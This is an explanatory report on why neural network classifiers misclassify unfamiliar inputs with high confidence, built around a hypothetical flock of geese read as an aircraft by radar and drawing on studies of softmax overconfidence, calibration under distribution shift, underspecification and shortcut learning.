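# Why neural networks misclassify unfamiliar inputs, and why retraining often fails to fix the cause

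## The geese on the radar: the example and the basic terms

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a radar echo "aircraft" or "bird". Many classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic units. A large set of numbers, called weights, determines what the units compute. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the network gives the right answers on examples whose answers people already know.

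Networks built this way can be very accurate on inputs that resemble their examples and badly wrong on inputs that do not. They often give these wrong answers with high confidence, where confidence is the probability that the network assigns to the category it chooses. Engineers usually respond by retraining the network, which means adding the failures to the examples with correct labels and adjusting the weights again. Retraining tends to fix the failures they collected, but it often does not remove the cause.

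### A flock of geese

Suppose engineers train a network to distinguish aircraft from single birds by their radar echoes, and it does so almost perfectly. Then a flock of geese crosses the beam in formation. The training examples included no flocks, and the network classifies this one as an aircraft with near certainty.

The geese example is hypothetical, which needs stating because people in the field often come to repeat illustrative stories as fact. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects decades of retellings of one such story, in which an army trains a network to find tanks in photographs but the network learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In some versions it is meant to separate American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts, and it relies on the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. The essay identifies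 no primary source and traces the tale to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. The geese serve here only as an illustration, and the evidence has to come from recorded cases.

### What happened at St. Louis

Real radars have apparently confused geese with aircraft. At about 7 a.m. on 9 November 2005, a large flock of migrating birds disabled the radar at Lambert Airport in St. Louis. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, said that about 3,000 birds, probably geese, had registered as 3,000 aircraft (St. Louis Public Radio, 2005). The radar, an Airport Surveillance Radar model 9, overloaded and crashed, according to AVweb's *3,000 Birds Disrupt Radar*, and controllers in Kansas City ran the airspace for about 15 minutes until St. Louis had a backup working. People also blamed flocks for crashes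 of the same model at Boston on 10 October and at Kansas City on 2 November. Officials had suspected migrating birds in November 1995 too, when radars in Omaha, Des Moines and Kansas City shut down for several hours. In the Los Angeles Times' *Birds May Have Caused Radar System Failures*, an FAA spokeswoman said that some systems could fail when tracking 700 targets.

Engineers wrote every rule this radar uses to decide what to put on a controller's screen, and no neural network was involved. *The ASR-9 Processor Augmentation Card (9-PAC)* (Pieronek, 1994) describes how the rules work. The radar divides the surrounding airspace into patches a sixteenth of a nautical mile deep and 1.4 degrees wide. The signal from each patch goes through 18 filters, each tuned to a different speed towards or away from the antenna, and a filter output above a threshold counts as a detection. Software then groups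 neighbouring detections into targets and discards weak ones that may be birds or insects, using a stricter threshold where targets are crowded together. It starts a track only if a target reappears over several turns of the antenna. The engineers had flocks in mind when they wrote these rules, but controllers were still complaining of overloads from migrating birds soon after the first sets entered service in 1990. *The Radar Correlation and Interpolation (C&I) Algorithms* (Elkin, 2001) describes an upgrade that addressed this with more rules, adding several self-adjusting maps of false targets, one of them specifically for birds.

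The St. Louis incident gives the hypothetical only limited support. It shows that geese can look like aircraft on radar, but the failure there happened because thousands of small targets overloaded a processor. The network in the example has plenty of capacity and misclassifies a single echo.

People misread unfamiliar echoes too. In the late 1940s, English radar operators saw vast shapes, sometimes several miles across, that hid real targets. They called these shapes angels, and as Knowing Machines' *Birds Through A Knowing Glass* recounts, scientists took about a decade to agree that they were migrating flocks. In October 2019, meteorologists at the US National Weather Service noticed odd radar activity over a wildlife refuge in Minnesota, thought it might be a fire and called the sheriff and the fire department. The echo came from 600,000 ducks that airboats had disturbed, according to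 NPR's *Unusual Radar Activity Discovered At Minnesota Wildlife Refuge* (2019). The meteorologists' first guess was wrong, but they could see that the echo was unusual, and they soon corrected themselves. A network with only two categories can't flag an echo as unusual unless somebody builds in a way to do it.

### How a network learns to sort echoes

Training replaces the engineers' rules with a search. The network starts with arbitrary weights, so its first answers are worthless. A loss function compares each answer with the correct label and returns a single number, large when the answer is bad and small when it is good. Calculus then supplies the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The procedure moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

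new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient for that weight)

If the gradient for some weight is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.05. Gradient descent repeats this process with the next few examples, often millions of times. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the fragility of trained networks, describes the result as an approximation to the function that links expected inputs to expected outputs. The word "expected" matters because the loss depends only on the training examples. An echo that resembles none of them contributes nothing to the gradient, so training does not directly shape the network's answer to it.

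The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples come, together with how often each kind of input occurs. In the goose example, it contains many aircraft, many single birds and no flocks. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its kind is rare or absent in the training distribution.

In *Identifying Biological Echoes in Radar Scans Using Machine Learning*, Mead, Paxton and Sojda (2008) trained neural networks on real bird echoes. The data came from NEXRAD, the American network of weather radars, whose archive ornithologists search for migrating birds. The researchers began with 40 sweeps, each the picture from one turn of the antenna at a fixed tilt. An expert had sorted the sweeps into biological echoes and non-biological ones such as rain. A sweep consists of thousands of small cells, and for each cell the radar records the strength of the echo, the average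 speed towards or away from the antenna and the spread of speeds. The researchers trained on 36 sweeps, tested on the other four and repeated this with different test sweeps until they had tested all 40. They counted a sweep as biological if the neural network classified at least 70% of its cells as biological.

The neural network classified all 40 sweeps correctly. Two simpler methods, naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, got 39 each. Naive Bayes combines the measurements as if they were independent pieces of evidence, and nearest neighbours copies the labels of the most similar stored examples. The paper reports the network's accuracy as over 98%, but adds that the expert had picked the sweeps as typical examples of one kind of echo, which are presumably the easiest to classify.

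Later results support this caution. Mead's master's thesis, *A System for Automating Identification of Biological Echoes* (2009), reports that on a larger set of sweeps, the neural network classified 96 out of 100 correctly and naive Bayes 83. Even these figures may be too high, because Mead balanced the two classes by duplicating some examples before splitting the data, so copies of the same sweep could land in both the training and test sets.

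Mead then turned to geese. Field observers, most of them around Aberdeen in South Dakota, had recorded the location, height and size of flocks, and Mead matched these records to single radar cells. He also took cells from rainy periods without birds. On 1,352 cells, half of them containing geese, the neural network was right 78.3% of the time and recognised 72.9% of the goose echoes. Naive Bayes was right 74.9% of the time but recognised only 57.9% of the goose echoes. Mead suspected that errors in matching the observers' positions to the radar's had lowered the scores. The drop from the earlier results also looks worse than it is, because those were scored on whole sweeps and these on single cells. A typical biological sweep combines the classifications of almost 37,000 cells, so many individual mistakes don't change the overall result.

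None of this documents the goose example, because Mead's network had geese among its training examples and sorted living things from weather, with no category for aircraft. The thesis does measure how hard goose echoes can be to classify, even for a network trained on them.

### The assumption that the future resembles the past

Testing a network on examples held back from training checks whether it has merely memorised its answers. These test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a good score predicts that the network will do about as well on future inputs if they resemble past ones.

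The condition is easy to overlook when the score is perfect. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (Sabziyan Varnousfaderani, Shihab and King, 2026) describes a network trained to tell birds from aircraft in camera images. It classified all 480 test images correctly, which the researchers attribute to the controlled dataset. The training and test images came from the same balanced collection, whereas images from an airport camera in fog would come from a different one.

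Once a classifier is in use, there may be no labels to score it against. Mead applied a network trained on the original songbird sweeps from around Lincoln, Illinois, to 12,437 new sweeps from two sites in Wisconsin and one in Montana. The new sweeps were unlabelled, so he could only check whether the output looked reasonable, and in some respects it did. Many of the sweeps classed as biological came from the hours when experts expect heavy migration. In the Milwaukee data, the classification changed 599 times over 4,213 consecutive sweeps, compared with about 2,800 times for random labels. Mead could use these checks to detect random output, but not to detect a network that consistently mistook some unfamiliar kind of weather for birds.

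Hand-written rules can contain the same assumption. A study of European songbird migration, *Bird migration flight altitudes studied by a network of operational weather radars*, discarded every echo above a certain strength as "non-bird", partly because such strong echoes had rarely occurred during migration in the study period. The cut-off corresponds to roughly 3,500 songbirds per cubic kilometre, so the rule would also discard any denser mass of birds. Anyone can read and dispute this assumption because it is one number with a stated reason, whereas in a trained network the assumption is spread over all the weights.

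### New conditions, missing categories and adversaries

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. The term covers situations that need different remedies.

Sometimes the categories are right but the conditions have changed. In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave the example of a speech recognition system trained on clear recordings of Americans without strong accents. It does very well on similar recordings but terribly on accented or noisy speech, even though the words are the same. An Air Force general described a starker case, an experimental target recognition program that did well until the sensor and viewing angle changed. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the actual rate was nearer 25%.

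In other cases, none of the available categories fits the input. A network that can answer only "aircraft" or "bird" will give one of those answers for a weather balloon, and more pictures of aircraft and birds will not make either answer correct. Somebody has to extend the list of categories or give the system a way to decline to answer. Amodei wanted a system that detects when an input looks like none of the classes it has seen and treats it with caution. Some bird-monitoring systems have extended the list instead. The radars used in *Contrasting seasonal responses to wind in migrating songbirds*, a study of migration over Israel, separate birds from other echoes and then sort the birds into types, including flocks. Sabziyan Varnousfaderani and colleagues built one classifier for flock shape, with twelve formations, and another for flock size.

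An adversary may also alter an input on purpose to force an error. Engineers use a gradient to work out how to change a network's weights during training, and an attacker can use a related gradient to work out how to change the input, often so slightly that a person would notice nothing. RAND, the American research institute, finds a precedent in the Second World War, when each side kept devising ways to defeat the other's radar. Deliberate attacks have a large literature of their own. This report covers errors that arise without an adversary, as in the geese example, from changed conditions or missing categories.

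The flock could be either of those two, depending on what "bird" means. If it means anything with feathers, the flock belongs to a known category and only the conditions are new. If the engineers meant "a single bird", the list has no correct answer for the flock. Both definitions fit the training data equally well, because every bird in them flew alone. The people who run the radar have to choose between the definitions, and their choice determines what they will later count as a repair.

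### A small model of the radar

A model with three inputs is enough to trace the error in detail. All its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

The model represents each echo by its strength *s*, track steadiness *t* and speed *v*. The scales are arbitrary, chosen so that the training aircraft score near 0.9 on each feature and the single birds near 0.1. The two categories are "aircraft" and "bird". The radar's operators use "bird" broadly, so the correct category for the flock is "bird".

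| Feature | Training aircraft | Training single birds | Flock of geese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo strength *s* | about 0.9 | about 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Track steadiness *t* | about 0.9 | about 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Speed *v* | about 0.9 | about 0.1 | 0.15 |

The flock's values are made up, but each has a reason. A strong echo can come from one large object or from many small ones, as Mead points out about raindrops, so the model's flock returns more than twice the signal of a typical training aircraft. Geese in formation hold a steady course, so the flock's *t* matches the aircraft's. They still fly at the speed of geese, so *v* stays close to the value for single birds.

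In the training data, every echo is either strong, steady and fast or weak, erratic and slow, so a network could sort every example correctly by using any one of the three features. The flock breaks that pattern. Its echo has the speed of a bird, the steadiness of an aircraft, and a strength far outside the range of the training data.

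## Why an unfamiliar input gets a confident answer

A classifier handles an unfamiliar echo with the same arithmetic as a familiar one. The network's last layer produces one raw score for each category, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of a category = e^(its logit) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all the listed categories)

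Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising one category's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against each other category by about 2.7, so modest gaps between logits become large gaps in probability.

The division also discards information. Logits of 5.7 for aircraft and 0 for bird give aircraft a probability of 0.997. Logits of −50 and −55.7 give the same probability, because only the difference between them matters. Two very low logits might have indicated that the echo was neither an aircraft nor a bird, but the probabilities don't show how low the logits were. The network can only choose from its list of categories, which *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) calls closed-set recognition.

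The closest softmax can come to "none of these" is an even split, which is also the right output for an input that resembles several classes equally. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give the example of a network trained on handwritten digits. It should divide its probability between 1 and 7 when a digit looks like something in between. It should also be uncertain about a picture of clothing, for a different reason: its training included no clothes. The network can learn to split its probability on ambiguous digits because they can occur in the training data, but no training example teaches it to do so for clothing.

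### The calculation for the flock

With two categories, softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is called the log-odds. Suppose that training has given the small radar model the following rule, with invented numbers as before:

log-odds of aircraft = 3s + 3t − 3

probability of aircraft = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Speed plays no part in this rule, since echo strength *s* and track steadiness *t* are enough to separate the training examples.

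| Echo | *s* | *t* | Log-odds of aircraft | Probability of aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.4 | 0.083 |
| Typical aircraft | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.917 |
| Flock of geese | 2.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 0.997 |

The model gives odds of about 11 to 1 that a typical aircraft is an aircraft, and about 300 to 1 that the flock of geese is an aircraft. Steadiness adds 2.7 to the log-odds in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from echo strength, which adds 2.7 for the aircraft and 6.0 for the flock. In the training examples, where strength ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, a stronger echo was better evidence of an aircraft. The model applies the same slope at the flock's strength of 2.0, where there were no training examples to correct it.

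The model's decision boundary is the line *s* + *t* = 1, where the log-odds are zero and the model's answer changes. The log-odds grow in proportion to an echo's distance from this line. The flock is about 2.4 times as far from the line as a typical aircraft. The calculation doesn't include whether any training examples were near the flock.

For the same reason, an unfamiliar echo can also get a low-confidence answer. A strong but completely erratic echo, with *s* = 1 and *t* = 0, is as unlike the training data as the flock is, but it happens to fall on the boundary, so the model gives it a probability of 0.5.

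### Why confidence can grow without limit

The radar model is a single straight-line rule, whereas a real network can bend its decision boundary around the data. Even so, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks becomes more confident away from the data.

The theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, like the rule in the radar model, but the weights differ between regions.

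Now take an input x and multiply all its measurements by a growing factor α. The theorem states that for almost every x, the network's confidence in some category approaches one as α increases. The proof has two steps:

1. The inputs αx lie along a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
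2. In that last region, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The logit with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others, its lead grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into a probability approaching one.

The theorem requires the categories to have different weights in each region, since the gap between two logits with identical weights would stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network will nearly always meet. The word "almost" in the theorem excludes the rare directions in which two categories' logits tie for the fastest growth. This happens in the radar model when *s* and *t* stay at zero and only the speed grows, which leaves the log-odds at −3.

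Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way to reduce confidence, only postpones the effect, because the largest logit's lead keeps growing as the input moves farther from the training data. The closed list of categories doesn't cause this overconfidence by itself. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, an older design in which each logit is a sum of contributions from stored training examples, and each contribution fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives the categories nearly equal probabilities.

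To measure how far from the data an input must be before a network becomes confident, the researchers multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. They did this 10,000 times for each of four networks. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three others trained on house numbers or small photographs. Most of the scaled images exceeded the maximum pixel brightness, so they were not valid images. But when the researchers forced the values back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

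A network's response to extreme inputs also depends on its design. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the outputs of very large, simple ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach straight lines along any direction from the origin, so they can grow without limit. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size, can prevent this growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of infinitely wide networks trained to completion within a fixed bound, however extreme the input. Small networks behaved the same way in their experiments.

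Their networks predicted quantities rather than categories. A bounded output would not by itself keep a classifier's confidence low. In the radar model, for example, log-odds of 5.7 already give 99.7% confidence.

### When outputs drift towards a constant guess

Multiplying every measurement by a large number can make an input unfamiliar, but images are rarely unfamiliar in this way. A sketch of a dog differs from a photograph even though its pixel values are ordinary. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied this second kind of unfamiliarity in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* and found that outputs tend to become less confident as inputs become less familiar.

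The researchers compared each network's outputs with the best constant guess, the single answer that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if the network had to ignore its input. For a standard classifier, this is the frequency of each label in training, so if the training data had equal numbers of ten kinds of object, the guess would give each kind 10%. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, and tested them on material such as blurred faces, sketches, and product reviews by new users. To measure how much each test set differed from the training data, they trained a simple model to tell the two apart. The more easily it could do so, the closer the networks' outputs came to the constant guess.

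Kang and colleagues traced this to how signals pass through a deep network. Training tunes each layer to amplify the patterns that help separate the training categories. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mainly from the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the signal to zero at a late layer, the remaining constants produced an output close to the label frequencies.

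Pearce and colleagues described a similar filtering effect two years earlier, and argued that drawings with two or three input measurements give a misleading picture of deep networks. They noted that softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images moderately well. In published tests, a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one 75% to 99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their criticism of simple drawings also applies to the radar model, which has no layers in which the flock's signal could fade. The model therefore illustrates how a confident error can arise, but is a poor guide to how often deep networks make one.

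The measurements by Hein and colleagues fit both accounts. Their digit network averaged 99.1% confidence on new digits, 82.1% on letters and 65.4% on pictures of clothing. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images but stayed far above 10%, the level it would have if the network rated all ten categories equally likely. A network trained on small photographs averaged 94.9% on new photographs from the same collection and 80.0% on house numbers.

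Kang and colleagues also found unfamiliar inputs that did not move a network's output toward the constant guess. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger internal signals than ordinary digits, and outputs further from the constant guess. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces reverted to the constant guess when the researchers blurred the pictures, but predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, and that the noise added a lot of uneven texture.

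The flock is more like the speckled faces than the blurred ones, because its echo has the strength and steadiness that the radar model uses to recognise aircraft. Pearce and colleagues found something similar when they measured what makes softmax confidence fail on unfamiliar images. The failures came less from extreme values than from overlap, meaning that the network's final layer represents an unfamiliar image much as it represents images from a training category.

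So Hein and colleagues' theorem matters most where a measurement can go well beyond its training range, as echo strength can. The drift towards a constant guess is more likely in deep networks with many inputs, when the unfamiliar input lacks the patterns the network learned to use. If the input contains those patterns for some other reason, the drift does little to prevent a confident answer.

A network that reverts to the label frequencies on unfamiliar inputs will still give confident answers if its training data are heavily unbalanced. If 99% of the training echoes were aircraft, it would give every strange echo a 99% probability of being an aircraft.

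### Calibration when conditions change

Engineers also need to know how far to trust a classifier's stated probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

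Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known early test of calibration under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, then degraded the test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. They compared an ordinary network with several methods for improving its probabilities, including temperature scaling and ensembles. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, chosen to give good calibration on held-back examples. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks (ten in this study), each trained from a different random start.

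| Calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Median | Exceeded on a quarter of the corrupted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 points | 28.8 points |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 points | 18.0 points |
| Ensemble | 3.7 points | 11.0 points |

Calibration got worse with increasing corruption for every method. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild corruptions but lost much of its benefit on severe ones, because Ovadia and colleagues had set its single parameter using clean images. On a dataset of online advertisements, temperature scaling gave a higher median calibration error than no correction when the data shifted. The researchers also showed their digit classifiers images from a collection that contained no digits, and most of the methods still gave high-confidence answers.

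Newer image classifiers behave differently from those networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the recent networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4 points, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 3.8 points.

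On a newly collected set of similar pictures, calibration error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent ones. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups. This reduced the recent networks' calibration error only because they had started out underconfident.

Correcting the underconfidence first can therefore make calibration worse on corrupted pictures. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary pictures from 9.4 points to 1.6. But on the most severely corrupted pictures, it left EVA's calibration error 3.4 points higher than without the correction.

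The improvement under shift also did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues retrained several of the networks on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. Calibration error again rose with the error rate, for ConvNeXt and BEiT as well as the older designs. The researchers infer that the earlier robustness came more from training on huge numbers of similar pictures than from the networks' design. A radar classifier would have no comparable collection of echoes to start from.

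More recent figures for images are better still. *M-PFT* (2026) tested models that link pictures to text on four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions. On the categories that the tuning covered, the average calibration error was 3.92 points without tuning and 2.03 with the best tuning method. Every picture showed something on the list of categories, so the figures do not cover inputs for which no listed answer is right.

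Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers. This differs from a softmax probability, but researchers can check it in the same way. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones, though two models scored better than the human tester.

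The largest gap between estimated and actual success was in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometry and then to attempt them. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of them. Open conjectures are hard as well as unfamiliar, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed to the gap.

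A good average can also hide a rare and serious error. The radar model is underconfident on its training data. It is almost always right there, but its typical confidence is 91.7%, so its calibration error is about 8.3 points. If one echo in a hundred were a flock, which the model always gets wrong with 99.7% confidence, the overall calibration error would rise only to about 9.2 points.

### False signs of life

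*Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026) shows that a model can score almost perfectly on a test and still make confident errors. Space scientists hope to use machine learning to recognise traces of life in samples from other worlds, where the chemistry may be unlike anything on Earth. Gupta and Adami tested the idea on artificial organisms because they could check every answer.

The organisms were computer programs in Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves and evolve. Each program was a string of nine instructions from a set of 26, so about 5.43 trillion strings were possible. Earlier researchers had tried every one and found that 36,171 could reproduce. Gupta and Adami trained a small neural network on most of these replicators and an equal number of random strings that could not reproduce. The network correctly classified 99.97% of the 7,236 strings held back for testing.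 Its only errors were two non-replicators that it classified as replicators.

The researchers then searched for strings that would fool the network. They ran 1,560 searches, each starting from a random string or one instruction repeated nine times. They changed one instruction at a time and kept a change only if it raised the network's confidence that the string was a replicator. Average confidence passed 75% within 50 queries and reached 100% by 150, yet the final strings could not reproduce. These strings tended to have instructions typical of replicators in the typical positions, but not the exact combination that makes a program work.

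Each of the 150 queries tested one proposed change, and the search discarded any change that did not raise confidence. News coverage blurred some details. Gough (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence is Easily Fooled in the Search for Life*, gives the test accuracy as 99.7% and describes the queries as 150 tweaks to the code.

The problem also affected models other than neural networks. Logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as the radar model, also reached 100% confidence on false replicators. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was least affected, with average confidence of 41% or 75% depending on the starting strings.

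The search accounts for much of the effect because it used the network's confidence as a guide, much as an adversary would. When the researchers accepted every random change instead, the highest confidence found in 300 queries averaged only 19% to 29%. A sample from Mars would not have been selected to fool the classifier, and it would arrive as a chemical spectrum rather than a string of instructions. Gupta and Adami say their experiment can only suggest a weakness in real-life detectors.

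The two false alarms in the ordinary test may matter more for a real mission, since they occurred without any search. The test included 3,618 random strings that could not reproduce, so the false alarm rate was about one in 1,800. At that rate, the network would misclassify roughly three billion of the 5.43 trillion possible strings as replicators. Two errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but only 36,171 of the possible strings are real replicators, so almost every string the network classified as one would be a false alarm. This problem was not visible in the test score because half of the test strings were replicators, compared with about one in 150 million of all possible strings.

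## What the network learned in place of the intended category

The small radar model classifies the flock as an aircraft because its rule uses echo strength and track steadiness and ignores speed. Nothing in the training data required that rule. Suppose training had produced this one instead, again with invented numbers:

log-odds of aircraft = 6v − 3

The speed model gives log-odds of 2.4 to a typical aircraft, which has a speed of 0.9, and −2.4 to a typical single bird, which has a speed of 0.1. These are the same scores that the strength-and-steadiness model gave. The flock's speed is 0.15, so its log-odds are −2.1, and the speed model correctly classifies it as a bird.

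| Probability of aircraft | Strength-and-steadiness model (3s + 3t − 3) | Speed model (6v − 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical single bird | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Typical aircraft | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Flock of geese | 0.997 | 0.11 |

Both models have the same loss on typical echoes, so the training data provides no basis for choosing between them. Test examples held back from the same source don't help either, because they contain no flocks.

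Many other rules fit equally well. If the constant is −3, any three weights on strength, steadiness and speed that add up to 6 will give typical echoes the same scores. With equal weights of 2, the model gives a 96% probability that the flock is an aircraft. If strength and steadiness always have equal weights, the model classifies the flock as a bird only when speed's weight reaches nearly three-quarters of the total.

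### How the starting weights can decide

The data don't determine which of these rules the network learns, so something else in the training procedure must. In the radar model, the starting weights can determine it. The gradient for each weight is the average, over all training echoes, of the model's error on the echo multiplied by the echo's value for that weight's feature. If strength, steadiness and speed are equal in every training echo, the three gradients are equal too. Each step then changes all three weights by the same amount, so any initial differences between them remain after training.

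For example, suppose the constant stays at −3 and the engineers stop training when a typical aircraft scores 2.4. If the weights for strength, steadiness and speed start at 1, 1 and −2, training adds 2 to each and produces the strength-and-steadiness model. If they start at −2, −2 and 4, training also adds 2 to each but produces the speed model. The loss is the same in both runs at every step, so the engineers can't use it to tell which model they are training.

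Real measurements are never perfectly equal, so real data would somewhat favor one rule over another. But a real network also has far more weights, and their starting values usually come from a random number generator, which is started with a number called the seed. Engineers rarely have a reason to care which seed they used.

### Same test score, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples but behave differently on other inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested how common this is by training the same network repeatedly and changing almost nothing except the random seed.

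The researchers first showed the problem in a simple model of an epidemic. The early growth rate of infections depends on how fast the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate the growth rate, but not to estimate those two quantities separately. A disease with a transmission rate of 0.4 a day and an infectious period of 5 days grows as fast at first as one with 0.3 a day and 10 days, yet the second has about twice as many people infected at its peak. In the researchers' own simulations, forecasts with the same fit to the early data predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

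In the image experiments, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They also started with BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. They tested all the copies on corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
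|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3 points) | 72.3% (0.2 points) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures also poorly predicted its score on corrupted ones, so an engineer could not have found the more robust copies by picking the best test result.

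The effect varied between tests. The copies differed little when brightness changed, and they had similar accuracy on ObjectNet. However, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of this disagreement follows from the low accuracy on ObjectNet, because two networks that are usually wrong can give different wrong answers. BiT's copies disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet pictures and 9% of the ordinary ones, so more training data and a larger network reduced the problem but did not remove it.

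D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical system that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was designed for places with too few doctors, where the camera may be a type missing from the system's training data. The researchers trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last stage of training. They tested them on 3,712 images from the usual sources and 287 from an unfamiliar type of camera. Accuracy varied more between copies on the images from the unfamiliar camera. After allowing for the greater variability of scores on small test sets, the researchers put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.7%.

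Two of the copies were almost identically calibrated on each of the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the unfamiliar type. A hospital that bought one of them therefore could not tell from the standard test how far to trust its probabilities with a new camera. A similar experiment on photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than overall, but the extra variation looked larger than chance would explain in only one of the four types examined.

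### Shortcuts

A network may learn to rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The object's shape, its number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and its position would each have been enough to tell them apart. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the objects.

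The rule the network learned depended on its design as well as its random seed. The network connected every pixel directly to every unit in its first layer, which made position an easy cue to use. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture.

If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, for example, a network can score well by detecting grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Collecting more pictures in the same way does not help much, because most cows in the new pictures will be standing on grass too.

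The same review describes a pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues studied in 2018. It did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, using cues such as a metal token on the scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped it predict pneumonia.

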